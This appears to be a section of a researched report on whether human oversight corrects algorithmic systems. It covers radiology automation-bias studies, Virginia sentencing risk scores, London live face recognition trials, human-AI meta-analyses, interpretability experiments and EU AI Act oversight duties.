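
The last column applies the two rates to 28 right AI ratings and 12 wrong ones. Someone who copied every AI rating would have got 70 percent right. Only the very experienced group did better, and only slightly.

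The reason is that people also override correct outputs. A reviewer improves on a system only if

share of outputs that are wrong × share of those corrected > share of outputs that are right × share of those spoiled

The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5 percent of the wrong ratings, which were 30 percent of the total, for a gain of 13.7 percentage points. They also changed 17.7 percent of the right ratings to wrong ones, for a loss of 12.4 points. The inexperienced radiologists gained 5.9 points and lost 14.2. The condition becomes harder to meet as a system improves. If 95 percent of the ratings had been right, the very experienced group's rates would have meant a gain of 2.3 points and a loss of 16.8, though radiologists would probably overrule a better system less often.

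These figures may not apply to an ordinary clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated. The system's error rate of 12 in 40 was also high. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that the researchers did not test the radiologists without the AI ratings. Some of the radiologists' errors might therefore have occurred anyway.

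In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels that can burst. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With 30 readings per group, the experiment shows a large effect on inexperienced readers but can't rule out a modest effect on very experienced ones.

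Radiologists may also look less carefully when the system finds nothing. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent when an AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer, and they spent less time looking at those cancers.

Readers' misplaced confidence makes a strict threshold more harmful than it looks. Suppose readers in the example examine every case and find 71 percent of targets when they work alone, but only 39 percent of those the system leaves unflagged. At a threshold of 1.34, they would find about 10 of the 25 unflagged targets, instead of the 18 they would find alone. At 2.90, they would find about 32 of 82 instead of 58. Raising the threshold would therefore increase the number of targets missed because of this confidence from about 8 to about 26.

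All three radiology studies test overriding. They gave readers little or no chance to discover a pattern of errors and report it.

### Judges and police officers

Judges have more authority than hotline workers to disregard a score. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores at sentencing, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. Defendants who scored below a cut-off received a recommendation for an alternative sentence. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Sex offenders had a different scale, on which a score above the cut-off allowed a longer sentence. Those just above it received sentences 34 percent longer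 than those just below.

So judges did not cancel out the effect of an essentially arbitrary cutoff. But they followed fewer than half of the recommendations for alternative sentences, and they used the scores less over time. The share of nonviolent offenders who were incarcerated did not change overall, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Judges made many of these overrides to be lenient towards young defendants, not to correct errors. Young people reoffend more often, so their scores were high, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with 15 points in a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), finds that strict adherence would have reduced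 imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether the judges' discretion improved on the tool therefore depends on how much one values leniency towards young people. A separate cut-off for young defendants would have made the same preference explicit and open to debate.

Discretion can also widen racial gaps, so the favourable result from Allegheny County does not hold everywhere. Virginia as a whole showed no detectable change, but the gap grew in the courts where judges responded most to the scores. This was partly because judges were more lenient with White defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score. Cheng and colleagues describe a study by Albright of bail in Kentucky, which found that judges' decisions with a risk tool were more racially unequal than either the tool's recommendations or the judges' own earlier decisions.

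Police officers who respond to live face recognition have much less time. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six deployments for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. Officers in a control room judged each alert before colleagues on the street stopped anyone. The researchers could analyse 42 alerts.

| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
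| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the wrong person | 14 |
| Officers stopped the right person | 8 |

The officers' judgment helped somewhat. At least 8 of the 42 alerts (19 percent) were correct, compared with 8 of the 22 stops (36 percent). But even if all the matches they rejected were false, officers acted on almost as many false alerts as they recognised. Fussey and Murray describe inconsistent decisions and a "presumption to intervene".

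Officers could not spot some errors by comparing faces. The watchlists drew on several databases, and the system sometimes flagged someone for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with. The officer could confirm that the face matched without knowing that the reason for the stop was out of date.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest. By the force's figures, 99.5 percent of live alerts in 2024–25 were true. That percentage describes the alerts themselves, so officers getting better at rejecting false ones can't explain it. Improvements in the software, its settings and the watchlists are more likely reasons.

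### Are people and machines better together?

Individual studies like these can be unrepresentative, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.07 to 0.39. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is 2.3 points. Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination did better when people outperformed the AI and worse when the AI outperformed people.

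The same team now has AI agents that search for new experiments, read them and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

| | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

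The update includes only generative AI, such as chatbots, and excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it is less relevant to most flagging systems than the earlier review. However, the same pattern appeared with newer technology. Only 171 of its 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some errors may remain.

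The update also found that people gained more from AI when the AI was stronger than they were. This is compatible with the 2024 finding that combinations did worst in those cases, because the update compared them with the person working alone, while the 2024 finding compared them with the AI working alone. A weak chess player who can consult a strong program will play much better than before, but will occasionally ignore its advice and lose games the program would have won.

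Comparing the combination with the better of the person and the system is also a demanding test. If the two are equally good, one will score higher in any given experiment by chance, and the researchers then compare the combination with that lucky score. Average accuracy may also matter less than the worst errors. An operator who prevents a rare disaster may be worth having even if they slightly lower the system's average accuracy, but the pooled figures don't measure this benefit.

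In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This offers some support for dividing the work, but the finding was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Does it help to see how the model works?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested whether people catch more of a system's errors when they can see how it reached its output. In the study, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's workings and others saw only its predictions. The model used either a few features of the apartment or many, but its predictions were the same in every version.

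Participants who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting the price it would give, but they did not follow its estimates more closely. Participants who saw a model's workings were also worse at correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload. Someone busy following the arithmetic may not ask whether the price makes sense.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) found little more benefit from human oversight in a medical setting. They gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI models in the study were deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

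| Help the clinicians received | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations were images highlighting the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model. With them, clinicians recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, an improvement that chance could explain. Because the models' errors followed a rule, the experiment comes closer than most to testing whether people notice a systematic fault. But each clinician saw only nine patients, so they had little chance to work out the rule.

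In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. This is consistent with the other experiments, because if an AI is usually right, explanations can raise average performance by persuading people to follow it, without helping when it is wrong. The finding was also exploratory, so it doesn't show that the explanations caused the gain.

The Allegheny County case shows how hard it is to choose what to display. If the tool had listed the values behind each score, a worker might have noticed a zero where the records showed several earlier reports. But a worker who trusted the list might have stopped opening the records, and so lost the independent information needed to override the score. An experiment could plant a few false values in the list and compare workers' decisions with and without it.

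After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing a probability with each output, teaching users about the system's reasoning, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America. His experiment didn't test any of these.

### Rules that require a person to oversee the system

Many governments rely on human oversight of algorithms. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require it in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). The evidence suggests that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable, give a false sense of security, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. An agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision, and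 that employee takes the blame for the tool's errors.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all, provide evidence that its form of human oversight works, and let the public review both. British police chiefs gave an example of what he fears when they defended a lower face-search threshold by citing human checks, even though most forces could not show that they had done the required audits.

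The Allegheny results are an obvious objection to the first step of Green's argument, since workers there made up for many wrong scores. Green could accept that and still ask each agency for evidence, because radiologists and London police officers did much worse, and a rule that only requires a person to be present treats all of these cases alike.

Another reply is that removing people from decisions could do more harm than relying on them too much. In Virginia, automatic sentencing would have sent many more young people to prison relative to older ones. This is a good argument against full automation, but it doesn't address Green's point about whether an agency should use the tool at all.

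A person can also listen to an explanation, give reasons and reconsider a decision, which people may value even if accuracy doesn't improve. This would justify a right to appeal to a human, but not telling the public that a human makes the system safe.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for signs that it isn't working properly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this in areas such as policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign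 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 14 clearly covers overriding the system's output, and its requirement about signs of malfunction covers noticing that something is wrong. It doesn't require that overseers be able to change the threshold or be told how past cases turned out. A hospital could comply while its nurses dismissed thousands of false alerts and had no way to get the setting reviewed. Being aware of automation bias may not help much. In the face-search experiment by Naser and colleagues, volunteers told to ignore similarity percentages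 did no better than those who weren't warned.

### What oversight needs

Independent information, time, authority and feedback about outcomes all plausibly help people correct a system. Researchers have tested some of these in experiments, but the only evidence for others is that they were present in successful cases.

| Condition | Have researchers varied it? |
|---|---|
| Independent information | Yes, in simulated alarm tasks |
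| Time | Indirectly, by giving people a second task |
| Authority to override one output | Not in the field studies of oversight |
| Authority to change the threshold | Yes, in simulations, but not for correcting a faulty system |
| Feedback about outcomes | Not to see whether people notice a badly set system |

The strongest evidence is that independent information helps people correct a system's errors. In Manzey and colleagues' simulated chemical plant, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them. The Allegheny caseworkers had the county's records, while London's control-room officers had little beyond the two pictures. But the radiologists had the whole image and still followed wrong ratings. It may also help if people form their own judgment before seeing the output, as the Allegheny caseworkers did. A hospital could test this fairly easily by hiding the AI rating from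 half of its radiologists until they had recorded their own.

The evidence on how time pressure affects oversight is less direct. Manzey's volunteers went back to ignoring alarms when a second task became more demanding. A hotline worker can spend several minutes on old records, while an officer watching a crowd has seconds before a flagged person walks away. These jobs differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of time.

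People cannot override an output without the authority to do so. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave a "mandatory" report uninvestigated, but they still did so for between a fifth and a third of these reports, depending on the data used. The Virginia judges had even more authority, but their decisions brought no detectable gain in public safety. People given authority over a score may use it to pursue other goals, which can be legitimate but is not the same as correcting errors.

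Being able to overrule individual cases also does not correct the setting. However often hotline workers overruled a wrong score, the next report would still arrive with a wrong score. In the simulations where people could choose a threshold, they often chose one that suited them better, but the researchers had not introduced a fault for them to find.

Feedback is most useful for noticing errors when operators pool it, because one operator rarely gets enough. Suppose a software update halves the PPV in the example from 7.7 to about 3.9 percent. An operator would need to know the true outcomes of about 260 flags to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, with a 5 percent risk of a false warning. At ten flags a day, that would take one operator more than five weeks, while thirteen operators who pooled their results would need two days. They could also pool their overrides, because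 a sudden rise in overrides may be the earliest sign of a fault, even if no single operator notices a change.

Pooling flags would still not reveal missed targets, so somebody also has to check unflagged cases. Someone must be responsible for reading the results and have the power to act on them. An organisation could test all of this by secretly moving the threshold in a training exercise with old cases, then recording how long anybody takes to report a problem and whether the report reaches the person who controls the setting.
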